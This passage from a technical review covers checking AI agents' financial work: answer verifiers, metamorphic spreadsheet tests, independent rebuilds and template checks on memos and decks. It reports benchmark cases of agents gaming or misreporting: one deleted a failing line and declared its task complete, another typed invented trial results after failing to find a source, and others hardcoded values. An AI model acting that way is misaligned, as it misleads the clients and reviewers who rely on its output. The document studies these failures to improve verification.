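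The multi-step answers in Agent Finance Reasoning are the closest to an analyst's work. FinVerify accepted 90 of them, 21 of which were wrong, and left 267 for human review. It rejected 200, but the dataset labels 65 of those as correct. FinVerify is supposed to reject an answer only when it has proved a violation, so nearly a third of these proofs seem to have started from a misread question or input, or enforced a requirement that the dataset's graders did not. Guan and colleagues did not analyse the causes in detail. A person should review the rejections before an agent acts on them, because the agent could otherwise change a correct figure.

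FinVerify had an advantage over the judge on three of the five sets, where it could read filings or filing tables that the judge never received. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, served as the judge, did all of FinVerify's extraction, labelled the 190 errors and wrote the answers in every set except Agent Finance Reasoning. A stronger judge with the same documents might close much of the gap with FinVerify. Guan and colleagues designed the protocols around the 190 errors and then tested FinVerify on those same answers, so it may do worse on new ones.

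They also did not test what each protocol contributes or compare the systems at equal abstention rates, which matters because a verifier can raise its precision by abstaining on hard cases.

### Where other systems get their numbers and formulas

Other systems differ in what they recompute and which values and formulas they trust. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) describes a system that puts more than 80 accounting and regulatory rules in the agent's instructions but does not separately check the answer.

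| System | What it recomputes | Source of the values | Source of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriFin* | A numerical answer | Filed XBRL facts | The question, filed relationships, a registry or the filing's text |
| *FinGround* | Ratios, margins and other derived figures | Table cells found by a search | 47 formula templates |
| AuditFlow, by Wang and colleagues | Numbers in the filing itself | Filed XBRL facts | Three groups of DQC rules |
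| The rule checker in *FinVerBench* | Totals and links between statements | The statements | 15 fixed relationships |
| VERAFI, by Akinfaderin and Subramanian | Nothing after the agent answers | Retrieved passages and web searches | Rules in the agent's instructions |

*VeriFin* relies most heavily on filed data. A language model proposes which items and formula to use, but for most items the filed value replaces the number the model extracted. Across six models and three test sets, *VeriFin* accepted no answer known to be wrong. This is less impressive for XBRLFiling, because *VeriFin* built that set's questions and reference answers from the same kind of filed relationship that its verifier uses. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, also gave only three wrong answers on that set, so there were few errors to catch.

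*VeriFin* also rejected many correct answers. For the weakest model on XBRLFiling, it rejected 73 correct answers and accepted 35. In one case, it compared a correct FY2025 answer with facts from FY2026. In another, it confused the value of property and equipment before depreciation with the value after it. The solver's arithmetic was sound in such cases, but the language model had given it the wrong problem. Guan and colleagues reused *VeriFin*'s Claude Haiku answers to XBRLFiling, so the published counts can be roughly compared. *VeriFin* accepted no wrong answers and rejected 46 correct ones, while FinVerify accepted one wrong answer and rejected 17 correct ones.

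*FinGround* doesn't need XBRL, so it can work on documents without tags. It finds the inputs in tables, picks a matching template and allows a difference of 0.5%, so a total of 410.0 would pass when Tarn's segments add up to 412.0. The system caught only 71.4% of errors that were within 5% of the true value. In a four-week trial, 24 analysts reported 27 errors it had missed, and just over half involved calculations whose inputs its search had not retrieved. The trial had no control group, and the analysts may have overlooked other errors.

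AuditFlow instead looks for errors in the filing. Wang and colleagues scored it on whether it found both the reported value and the value that the rules imply. The rule checks alone found both for 86.7% of the 1,000 violations. Adding three cooperating agents raised the score to 87.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but three of the other five models scored lower than the rule checks alone. When the researchers removed the rule checks in a smaller test of 300 violations, Sonnet's score fell from 88.7% to 62.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 83.3% to 23.3%. Every case contained a known violation, so these tests don't show how often the system would flag a correct filing.

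Akinfaderin and Subramanian report that, in VERAFI, adding the rules to the instructions raised factual correctness from 90.4% to 94.7%, as scored by an AI judge. The questions covered filings from only four companies. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but its retrieval hit rates are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests there were about 21. If so, the gain amounts to less than one additional correct answer. Giving an agent the rules in advance takes little effort and may prevent some mistakes, but someone still has to check whether the agent followed them.

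### When the company files nothing

If Tarn were private and had sent the investment firm a spreadsheet of its results, there would be no tags or filed relationships to recompute from, and perhaps no audit. FinVerify's results suggest that this would make errors much harder to catch. It rejected 94 of the 96 wrong numerical answers on XBRLFiling, but only 29 of 147 on FinQA and TAT-QA, where it had just text and tables. The questions differ in other ways too, so missing tags may not explain the whole gap.

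The checker has to build a substitute for the answer key from the company's own records, starting with the general ledger, which lists every transaction by account. Adding up the Service accounts for FY2025 should give 150.0. This check finds copying mistakes and sales recorded in the wrong category. It could miss an invented sale, because the same company produced both documents and the sale could appear in each.

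Bank statements are better evidence because an outside party produces them, especially if they come directly from the bank. But they record cash, so they won't match revenue without an adjustment for unpaid bills. If customers owed Tarn $50.0 million at the start of the year and $58.0 million at the end, it should have collected about $404.0 million, which is its $412.0 million of revenue minus the $8.0 million increase in unpaid bills. Sales taxes, advance payments and bad debts will change the figure somewhat. If the bank received only $350 million from customers, the checker should not accept the revenue figure without an explanation.

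A checker can recompute individual items from the prices and dates in contracts. If Tarn's financial year ends on 31 December, a $1.2 million service contract that runs for 12 months from 1 October should normally add $0.3 million to that year's revenue. An agent that counted the whole contract would overstate revenue by $0.9 million. The contract doesn't show whether Tarn did the work or the customer paid, so the checker still needs service records and bank receipts.

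A contract can also supply the formula. Private companies often report "adjusted" profit, which leaves out costs that management considers unusual, and no filed relationship defines it. If a loan agreement defines adjusted profit, the checker should use that definition to test whether Tarn is meeting the loan's terms. For other purposes, the client should choose a definition before the agent starts. Similarly, if a question includes a formula, FinVerify uses it instead of the one in its registry.

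Cross-totals can be checked without an outside document. Sales by customer, by product and by month should all add up to the same revenue, but the check works only if the checker knows that each list is complete. *FinVerBench* tested checks of this kind by changing single numbers in the statements of 43 large companies. Its 15 fixed relationships raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of the errors. An extended set of 30 relationships caught every error but also flagged every correct set of statements. One of the added relationships treated equipment spending as all of a company's investing cash flow, which also includes items such as acquisitions.

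Language models made the same mistake. In nine of the 14 model runs in *FinVerBench*, the model flagged at least 95% of the correct statements. GPT-4.1, for example, added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The sum was right, but the simplified statement left out other current assets. The instructions had listed simplified subtotals to check, which probably encouraged such errors. For a private company's summary accounts, the checker should ask for the full list of components before testing a total, and give no verdict if the company can't supply it.

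## Testing a model by changing its inputs or rebuilding it

A checker can confirm Tarn's FY2025 revenue in a filing, but no document contains its FY2029 cash flow or the value of the business. For those numbers, the checker has to test the calculation itself. They can change the model's inputs and see whether the results move as they should, or have someone else rebuild the model from the same sources and compare the two versions.

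### Metamorphic testing

A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know how changing the inputs must affect it. For example, the sine of 49° must equal the sine of 409°, because adding a full turn of 360° doesn't change the sine. If a program returns values that differ by more than rounding error, it has a fault. A rule like this is called a metamorphic relation, and testing a program against such rules is called metamorphic testing.

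Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. They pointed out that testers usually set a test aside once a program passes it, although they could use it to create further tests. In one of their examples, a program finds the shortest route through a large network. Checking the answer directly is hard, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest route back must have the same length. The tester needs to know the subject well enough to think of such relations.

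*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) called it unpromising to enter test values and check the results, because there is usually no realistic way to know what a complex spreadsheet's results should be. Poon, Kuo and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing as an answer in *How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?* (2014). They gave five people without IT training a one-hour lesson and five real spreadsheets that contained their developers' own mistakes. The participants then spent about an hour on each spreadsheet, looking for inputs that would affect an output in a predictable way when changed.

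Together they found 43 different relations, and the researchers ran five pairs of tests on each. A third of the relations exposed a fault, as did 24% of the test pairs. The relations caught all six types of fault in the sample. Incorrectly copied formulas were the easiest to detect, and wrong ranges and wrong cell references were the hardest. The average participant found 43% of the relations, and 37% of the relations were each found by only one person, so it helps to have two people draw up the list.

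The experiment is limited because its five spreadsheets covered subjects such as household expenses and air quality, not company valuation, and all were known to be faulty. Poon and colleagues also show that some relations are much weaker tests than others. In their example, a supermarket wants to count its fast-selling products that make no profit, but the formula counts slow-selling ones with a profit of exactly zero. Adding ten fast-selling, unprofitable products should raise the count by ten, but the faulty formula's count doesn't change. Setting every product's profit to zero should also raise the count, but this test can miss the error because the faulty formula's count may rise too.

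### Relations for a financial model

Every relation for a financial model holds only under certain conditions. A checker who ignores them will raise false alarms.

| Change to the Tarn model | Expected result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Set all growth rates to zero | Revenue stays at 412.0 in every forecast year | No acquisition, price rise or new contract enters the forecast separately |
| Multiply every money input by 1.1 | The value rises by 10%; margins and other ratios stay the same | The change covers all money inputs, including debt and any fixed threshold, such as a minimum cash balance |
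| Raise the discount rate | The value of the business falls | All forecast cash flows are positive and don't depend on the rate, which stays above long-term growth |
| Split Service's 150.0 into lines of 90.0 and 60.0 | Total revenue and the value stay the same | Both lines keep Service's growth rate and margin |
| Add 10.0 of existing debt | The value of the owners' stake falls by 10.0 | The discount rate doesn't depend on the amount of debt |

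The last relation catches a model that never subtracts debt from the value of the business. Poeltl and colleagues note that skipping a step like this still produces a reasonable-looking number.

The condition on the discount rate is easy to overlook. Suppose a project brings in 100 next year and costs 110 the year after, perhaps to restore a site. It is worth −4.5 at a discount rate of 5% and 3.8 at 15%. The model is correct to show the value rising with the rate, because a higher rate shrinks the later payment by more than the earlier receipt.

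A checker can automate these tests in a copy of the workbook. *When, why and how to test spreadsheets* (2008) notes that some automated tests don't need macros, but warns that computer arithmetic can make two results that should be equal differ in a distant decimal place. The test should therefore allow a small difference, such as 0.01.

### A hardcoded number and a wrong discount rate

Suppose a simplified version of the Tarn model forecasts a cash flow of $20.0 million next year, growing 2% a year forever. At a 9% discount rate, the business is worth 20.0 / (0.09 − 0.02) = $285.7 million. The checker multiplies every money input by 1.1. The cash flow should rise to $22.0 million and the value to $314.3 million.

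If the model returns 307.1, some of the cash flow hasn't moved. Here, the agent typed 5.0 of the 20.0 directly into a formula, so only 15.0 responds to the inputs. The new cash flow is 15.0 × 1.1 + 5.0 = 21.5, and 21.5 / 0.07 = 307.1. The value should have risen by 28.6 but fell 7.1 short, or 25%, which matches the share of the cash flow that the agent hardcoded. A scan of the formulas might also find the typed 5.0, but the relation measures its effect on the valuation.

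The other relations would miss this fault. A higher discount rate still lowers the value, and splitting a segment still leaves the total unchanged.

An agent may also type in every number instead of writing formulas. In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) asked a ChatGPT add-on to price a stone wall. It returned the correct bid, $1,684.80, but the sheet had no formulas, although the prompt had asked for them. Raising the wage and the price of stone by 10% should have raised the bid to $1,853.28, but without formulas the bid could not change.

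Now suppose that every formula works, but the agent has chosen the wrong discount rate. Tarn's risks justify 10%, and the agent used 9%. The value should be $250.0 million, so 285.7 is about 14% too high. The model still satisfies every relation in the table. Scaling, for example, works at any rate r above the growth rate g:

1.1C / (r − g) = 1.1 × C / (r − g)

Metamorphic relations compare runs of the same model, so they can't detect an error that is in both runs, such as a wrong discount rate or a forecast that starts from FY2024 revenue of 380.0 instead of 412.0. A source check can catch the wrong revenue figure, but the discount rate is a judgement, and competent analysts disagree about it.

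### Extreme but plausible inputs

The base case tests only some of a model's formulas. If the forecast shows a profit every year, it doesn't test how the workbook handles a loss. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on controlling spreadsheets, people tend to choose test cases that confirm a program works, when they should choose ones likely to break it. Setting every input to 0 or 1 is a quick start, but Grossman and colleagues caution that such trivial tests find only certain errors and can't verify accuracy.

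A bad year that could really happen is a more informative test. Suppose Tarn's revenue falls 30% to $288.4 million. Half of its $362.6 million in operating costs can't be cut, and the other half falls in line with revenue, so costs come to about $308.2 million and Tarn makes an operating loss of about $19.8 million. If the model calculates tax as 25% of profit, ignoring interest, the tax is negative, and the model adds $5.0 million to Tarn's cash as if the government had sent a refund. Many tax systems would only let Tarn set the loss against later profits, so the model would overstate Tarn's cash in the year when it is most likely to run short.

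The checker should also look at what happens when the cash runs out. A sound model shows either new borrowing and the interest on it or a clear warning, while a poor one just lets the cash balance go below zero. The balance sheet should balance throughout the test.

The corners of a sensitivity grid are also worth checking. If the grid pairs a discount rate of 5% with long-term growth of 6%, the formula gives 20.0 / (0.05 − 0.06), or −$2,000 million. This result is meaningless because the formula doesn't apply when growth exceeds the discount rate, so the workbook should block the combination.

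The checker should save these inputs and their results. When the agent later corrects one part of the workbook, rerunning the inputs shows whether anything changed that shouldn't have. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* describes this as a good use of test values even without an answer key, because the earlier results serve as the standard. Those results may still be wrong, so a match only shows that the correction introduced no new errors.

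### Rebuilding the model independently

In an independent rebuild, a second person or agent builds the model from the same source bundle and instructions without seeing the first workbook. This applies the pseudo-oracle method from software testing to a spreadsheet. Comparing the two workbooks can reveal that the first agent took a number from the wrong row, an error most metamorphic relations would miss.

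If each builder chooses their own growth rates and discount rate, the two valuations will differ even when neither contains a mistake. To test the calculation, the client should give both builders the same assumptions. The second builder should still take the historical figures from the filings, since copying the first agent's inputs would also copy any errors in them.

The checker should then compare the workbooks line by line, starting with the historical figures. Suppose both show FY2025 revenue of 412.0 and operating income of 49.4, but next year's cash flow is 20.0 in the first and 18.6 in the second, giving valuations of 285.7 and 265.7. The mistake must lie between operating income and cash flow, and the checker might find that the first agent left out 1.4 for customers who pay late. Comparing only the valuations would make the error harder to find, and would miss it if another error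 cancelled it out.

Engineers have long used mismatches to detect errors, but it is much harder to know what a match proves. The Airbus A310, for example, had two programs for its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected when their outputs differed by more than a set amount.

### How much agreement proves

Two builders who make mistakes independently will rarely both be wrong about the same number. Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers' mistakes are independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

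Six of the programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and the failure rates in the paper imply that independent mistakes would have caused only about 126 such cases. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students assumed they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which isn't reliable at limited precision. Students at different universities also made some of the same mistakes.

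Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result covered one small problem and did not mean that multiple versions are useless. They also counted programs as failing together whenever they failed on the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed. Comparing the outputs would have caught any such cases.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They varied the agent software, the model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The failures came from a few recurring mistakes, many of them in difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

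Even so, combining programs helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three, which cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed, so the others must have averaged about 416 failures, more than the average single program. A user without an answer key couldn't have told which kind of group they had.

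Language models also share errors on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of the agreement is chance, because a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers. A spreadsheet cell can hold many more wrong values, so two careless slips will seldom produce the same number. But two agents that misread a filing in the same way will still produce the same wrong number.

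Different models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The typical range for people is 0.1 to 0.3, but that comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. If three models all forecast that Tarn will grow 7% a year, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

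Buying the second agent from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more errors. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the two models have no publicly stated connection. Two runs of the same agent are an even weaker test. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that older experiments relied on separate human teams, whereas a user of language models can only vary settings such as the model, the language and the prompt. Grossman and colleagues got different workbooks from the same prompt, but variation between runs doesn't make the runs' errors independent.

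Agreement between two builders is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 10 of every 100 figures wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81 figures and both are wrong on 1, on average. Even if every pair of mistakes matched, only 1 in 82 agreed figures would be wrong. Now suppose that when the first builder is wrong, the second makes the same mistake half the time and is right the other half. They then agree on 90 figures, of which 5 are wrong. The error rate among agreed figures is 5.6%, compared with at most 1.2% when mistakes are independent.

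A second builder catches more mistakes if it is unlikely to make the same ones as the first. One builder can take the historical figures from the tagged data and the other from the printed filing. A person who knows the industry may notice a misreading that two AI models share. Before either builder starts, the client should clear up anything ambiguous in the instructions, such as the exact valuation date. Excel's NPV function values cash flows as of one period before the first cash flow, so two agents that use it without adjustment will agree on a value for the wrong date.

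## Checking memos and slide decks against a template

The investment committee will mostly read Tarn's numbers in the memo and the deck, so both need checking even when the workbook's calculations are correct. Firms usually have templates for both that set the headings, required tables, disclaimers, fonts and colours. Software can compare a finished file with its template at four levels, and a file that passes at one level can still fail at the next.

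| Level | What the software reads | How the Tarn deck might fail |
|---|---|---|
| File format | The code inside the file | A chart refers to a data file that is missing from the package |
| Completeness | Headings, tables, disclosures and placeholders | The risk slide still contains "[insert largest customers]" |
| House style | Fonts, colours, number formats and positions | One table gives revenue in millions and the next in thousands |
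| Rendering | An image of each page | The last line of the recommendation runs off the slide |

### How software checks each level

Current Word, Excel and PowerPoint files follow the Office Open XML standard. Each file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, most of them in XML, a text format that labels every piece of content. The standard includes schemas, which define what elements each smaller file may contain and in what order. A validator, such as the one in Microsoft's Open XML SDK, checks a file against the schemas and lists the violations. The checker should also open the file in the program the client uses, because a file can satisfy the schemas and still trigger a repair message.

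A file that opens may still not contain what the client asked for. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested three commercial agents on 50 hard editing tasks, each involving a workbook, a deck and a document. Depending on the agent, 92% to 100% of the file sets were valid, but none met every requirement of its task. Meeting every requirement is a strict standard, and no person reviewed the outputs, so some may have been usable.

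A completeness check starts with the list of required files. *EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 240 office tasks. Depending on the combination, 10% to 56% of runs left out a required file or returned an empty one. Within each file, code can compare the headings and tables with the template's list, search for leftover placeholders such as "TBC", and confirm that the disclaimer matches the approved wording. Checking headings causes false alarms, for example when an agent writes "Key risks" instead of "Risks" or enlarges ordinary text instead of applying a heading style.

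An agent can also change parts of a template that it should have left alone. On Wu and Wu's easy tasks, OpenAI's Codex made all 50 requested edits correctly, but it also made a hidden sheet visible in eight workbooks. Comparing the fixed parts of the file with the original template catches such changes.

Code checks a file against the house standards, which the client wrote before the work began, by reading the font, size, colour and position of each piece of text and the number format of each cell. Text often inherits its font from the slide layout, so the code has to read the layout too. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes a deck whose main accent colour was Netflix's red, although the bank's standards called for blue. A program could have found this by listing the colour codes in the file. *DUET* (2026), a paper on agents that solve tasks and agents that grade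 them, includes a checklist for finished workbooks. One item is a date that appears as 45841 instead of 7/3/2025, which happens because Excel stores dates as day counts.

Rendered slides need their own check because the file stores the size of a text box but not the height of the text inside it. Seven lines of 12-point text, at 14.4 points per line, need 100.8 points, so they overflow a box 90 points high. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) tells agents to estimate these heights in advance, then take a screenshot of every slide, inspect it and fix any problems. It also compares bounding boxes, the rectangles around each element, to detect overlaps. Designers sometimes overlap elements on purpose, such as a label on top of a chart, so someone has to look at the flagged slides.

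A model that reads images can find cut-off text and missing charts in the screenshots, but some faults don't appear there. For example, PowerPoint doesn't show an empty placeholder in a slide show, so only the completeness check will find it. Conversely, a deck can specify the correct font and still overflow on a computer that lacks it and substitutes a wider one. *Beyond Code and Pixels* (2026), which tested slide generators on 72 requests, looked for severe overlap, clipping and elements outside the page, but only on slides that rendered successfully. Anyone copying this method should count the failed slides separately, or a generator that often fails will look better than it is.

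### Comparing repeated figures across files

An agent often drafts the deck before it has finished the workbook, so an outdated figure can remain in the final deck. For example, if an earlier version of the Tarn model had FY2025 revenue of 405.0 and slide 7 still shows that number, none of the four template checks will flag it, because the slide looks normal.

To find such figures, the checker builds a table of every number that appears more than once across the workbook, memo and deck. Each row includes the number's binding, because matching on digits alone would not connect 412.0 with 405.0. The checker then converts the numbers to one unit and compares each with a reference cell in the workbook. The allowed difference is half a unit in the last printed digit, as in the value check by Zhu and colleagues.

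| Location | As printed | In $ millions | Allowed difference | Difference from the workbook | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workbook, income statement | 412.0 | 412.0 | Reference | None | Checked against the 10-K |
| Memo, page 1 | $412 million | 412 | 0.5 | 0 | Accept |
| Deck, slide 3 | $0.41bn | 410 | 5 | 2 | Accept |
| Deck, slide 7 | 405.0 | 405.0 | 0.05 | 7 | Reject |

Comparing every figure with the most precise version catches errors that rounding can hide. If the checker compared slide 7 only with slide 3, it would miss the error, because $405 million also rounds to $0.41bn. Someone must first trace the most precise version to the filing, since three files can contain the same wrong number.

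Correcting slide 7 may not be enough, because the agent may have used 405.0 in other calculations. With 405.0, growth from 380.0 is 6.6% instead of 8.4%, and Service's share is 37.0% instead of 36.4%. A search for "405" would miss both wrong percentages, so the checker should recompute every derived figure in the deck from the reference cells.

Figures that seem to conflict may cover different periods. Lau and colleagues report a pitch deck with revenue of $189.5 billion on one slide, labeled "LTM" (last twelve months), and $201.0 billion for 2025 on the next. They treat the two as conflicting values of one metric, but if the periods ended on different dates, both figures could be right, and the deck's fault would be that it didn't explain the difference. The checker should compare the periods before rejecting either number.

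Statements in a document can contradict each other even when all the numbers agree. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, the agent had to change the definition of a late flight to a delay of 15 minutes or more. It updated the rule, but the summary still described a flight delayed by 15 minutes as on time. A table of repeated figures won't catch this, so the checker should also list the definitions and thresholds that changed and reread each statement that depends on them.

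A deck can also omit something important from the memo. *OmniPresent* (2026) describes a system that produces slides, a poster and a web page from a scientific paper, with separate checks for conflicts and gaps. The conflict check flags a mismatch such as 95% accuracy on the poster and 92% in the slides. The gap check requires any finding prominent enough for the poster or web page to appear in the slides too. For Tarn, the equivalent would be to require every major risk in the memo to appear in the deck. *OmniPresent* applies its checks to the plans for each format, so a firm that adopts them should repeat the comparison on the finished files.

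It is unclear how common these conflicts are. Liu and colleagues recorded inconsistencies between files in at most 2.5% of tasks for any of the eight combinations, compared with wrong facts or calculations in 15% to 56%. But only a quarter of the tasks centred on coordinating several files, and the count covers only violations the scoring rules could identify. Bankers wrote much more detailed consistency criteria for Lau and colleagues, and the best model met 66% of them. An AI judge applied those criteria, and in a comparison with human grades it passed 23% of the consistency criteria that people had marked as failed. Code that works through a table of figures is more reliable than an AI judge for plain numerical comparisons.

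### Charts, labels and text

An editable PowerPoint chart normally stores its numbers in two places, an embedded workbook and a separate copy that PowerPoint uses to draw the bars. A script that updates only the embedded workbook leaves the old bars on the slide until somebody opens the chart data. An agent can also type labels by hand instead of linking them to the data, so the slide could show "412.0" above a bar drawn at 405.0.

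Code can compare the embedded data with the Tarn workbook, the drawn values with the embedded data, and the labels, title and legend with the drawn values. Agents can keep all of these consistent. Another of Wu and Wu's tasks required correcting California's electricity total for one month from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours, a difference that a reader could easily overlook. The agent WorkBuddy made the correction in the workbook, the chart, the chart's embedded data and the written conclusions.

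If the agent pasted the chart as a picture, the slide contains no data for code to read. An image-reading model or a person then has to estimate the values from the bars. Requiring editable charts in the template is simpler.

A chart can mislead even when its numbers are correct. If the revenue chart's axis starts at 370, the FY2024 bar is 10 units high and the FY2025 bar is 42, so revenue appears to have quadrupled, though it grew 8.4%. Code can flag any bar chart whose axis doesn't start at zero.

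Text that contradicts its chart is harder to find. Research on scientific papers provides some criteria for recognising it. *THEMIS* (2026), which tests whether models can spot signs of fraud, separates contradictions about values from contradictions about trends, and lets the model answer "not sure" when a figure is unreadable. *FMMD* (2026) collected peer reviewers' complaints about figures, in categories that include conflicting data, legends that don't match the text, and differences in sample size or conditions. For business reports, *EvidFuse* (2026) checks whether text and chart use the same metric, unit, time range and comparison group.

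For simple trends, once a model has extracted the claim, code can compare it with the chart's data. Suppose a slide's title is "Revenue fell in FY2025" and its chart shows 380.0 followed by 412.0. The extracted claim has a series (revenue), a period (FY2024 to FY2025) and a direction (down). In the chart, revenue rises by 32.0, so the code rejects the title. A title such as "Service protects Tarn from downturns" is a judgement, so code can't test it this way.

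### What benchmarks of decks and documents have found

Lau and colleagues' benchmark is the closest to the Tarn job. It has 100 tasks that junior investment bankers perform, and each took a human banker five hours on average. The agents received a request, documents and data tools, and had to produce workbooks, decks and reports. About half of the tasks involved PowerPoint. Bankers wrote an average of 150 pass/fail criteria per task and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 10.

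GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, failed nearly half of the criteria and met all the critical ones on 2% of tasks. When 21 bankers rated deliverables from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, they considered none ready to send without changes. One agent's script for a one-page slide about Zoom crashed on a line that styled the table borders. The agent deleted the line, declared the task complete and scored 11 out of 100. Looking at the rendered slide might have revealed the problem.

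The models in that study date from early 2026 or earlier, but tests of newer models have also found large gaps. On the hardest tasks in the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than four other models on presentations, but all five scored between 3.5 and 6.1 out of 100 on tasks that required several coordinated files.

These benchmarks divide the checking differently, which affects what their scores mean. MBABench-2.0, by Poeltl and colleagues, covers only workbooks, but the table includes it because its criteria for structure and format resemble a template.

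| Benchmark by | Code checks | An AI judge checks | People check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Nothing separately; the judge can run code | All criteria, including accuracy, formatting and consistency | A sample of the judge's grades, and whether work is ready to send |
| Liu and colleagues | Valid files, editable content, facts, formulas and agreement between files | Spacing, balance and polish, using an image-reading model | 240 outputs, to test the automated scores |
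| Wu and Wu | All requirements | Nothing | No agent outputs |
| Poeltl and colleagues | Final answers and 19 other criteria | The remaining 109 criteria | 12 workbooks, to test the judge |

Benchmarks differ in how much of the score they base on code. On tasks with a visual component, Liu and colleagues give code 70% of the score and the image-reading model 30%. They score single documents and spreadsheets with code alone. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build agents that turn a brief and source documents into a deck that follows a company's template. Code determined 21% of the slide score, and AI judges determined the rest.

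Other slide benchmarks split the grading into smaller questions. *PresentBench* (2026) has 238 tasks with an average of 54 yes/no checks each, and found persistent weaknesses in layout, design and faithfulness to the source documents. *PPT-Eval* (2026) gives partial credit on 120 tasks in which agents operate PowerPoint through its normal interface. *ReDeck* (2026) scores a deck separately on the facts it conveys, whether it renders cleanly, how it looks and how it organises the information. The same image-reading model gives all four scores, so misreading a slide could affect more than one of them.

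Some evaluations rely on people instead. In GDPval, a 2025 benchmark covering 44 occupations, experts compared pairs of deliverables. Poeltl and colleagues call this method costly to scale and hard to reproduce. In *EditPPT* (2026), a study of slide editing, the human raters saw only rendered slides, which show whether text overlaps but not whether a chart still contains its data.

### What a score for form leaves out

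A file can earn many points without containing any of the requested work. Many of MBABench-2.0's 129 criteria concern structure and format, and Poeltl and colleagues warn that an agent would generally score around 50% by returning the input workbook unchanged. That workbook contains instructions, assumptions and questions, but no finished model.

An agent's score should therefore be compared with the score of an unchanged file. If that score is 50, Claude Fable 5.1, which averaged 90.1 at its highest reasoning setting, gained about 40 of the 50 points available, or 80%. To pass a task, an agent had to answer every numerical question correctly and meet all but a few of the other criteria. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

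Some benchmarks give an unchanged file less credit. Wu and Wu tested 100 unchanged inputs, 50 easy and 50 hard, and their checks rejected all of them. On the hard tasks, an unchanged file gets full marks for preserving existing content and none for the requested changes, for a total of about 20 points out of 100. It fails because passing requires every check to succeed. A firm can test its own checklist the same way by scoring the blank template. Any criterion the blank template passes gives the agent credit for the firm's own formatting.

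Good presentation can also distract reviewers from flaws in the content. Liu and colleagues describe a slide about NVIDIA with a readable, editable table that listed the gross margin as 64.0% instead of 64.6% and had the wrong operating expenses and income for the previous year. In the study by Lau and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the nine models on presentation, but most of the key values in its spreadsheets were hardcoded. Many bankers who compared pairs of deliverables later acknowledged that they had forgotten to check for hardcoded values.

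The total score is also a poor measure of appearance. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same task, bankers preferred the formatting of the higher-scoring deliverable 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and preferred its accuracy 83% of the time. The comparison covered only 30 pairs, but a firm that cares about both qualities should report them separately.

### Required sections that invite invention

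A template can lead an agent to make things up. In one task, Lau and colleagues asked for a table comparing several drugs, including eblasakimab, with footnotes naming specific trials and sources. The agent noted that it needed a firmer source for eblasakimab, searched for the manufacturer's filings and found none. It then typed precise trial results into the slide anyway. A check for empty cells would have passed this invented row, but would have failed the row if the agent had left it blank for lack of a source.

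Scoring can also encourage an agent to invent an entry instead of leaving a row blank. Suppose a filled row earns one point, a blank earns nothing, and reviewers catch one in five invented entries and give those nothing. An invented entry then earns 0.8 points on average, so a blank scores better only if the penalty for each caught invention is more than four points. If a justified "not available" earns the full point, inventing has no advantage even without a penalty.

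The template should therefore accept three kinds of entry in a required field: a value with its source, "not available" with a list of the places searched, or "not applicable" with a reason. Lu and colleagues leave criteria that don't apply out of the average instead of scoring them as zero. For example, analysts don't value banks with the usual DCF, so their benchmark drops its discount rate criteria for banks and calls for a model based on dividends. A template that required a discount rate for every company would push the agent to supply a useless one for banks.

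An agent could also write "not available" to avoid a difficult search. The reviewer should check that entry like any other "not disclosed" claim. The template can also list fields that always need a value. Tarn's 10-K reports its revenue, so that field needs a number. "Not available" might be the right entry for the share of customers who renew their service contracts, which many companies never publish. Lau and colleagues did not test whether allowing "not available" would have stopped the agent from inventing the trial results, so a firm that allows it should still check the sources of the fields the agent fills in.

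## Grading assumptions and reasoning that no rule can settle

A template can require the Tarn memo to state a discount rate, and code can confirm that the workbook gives the same one. Neither check shows whether 9% is reasonable. The client could ask a senior analyst to build the same model and mark the agent down wherever the two models differ, but that works only if one competent analyst's numbers can serve as an answer key.

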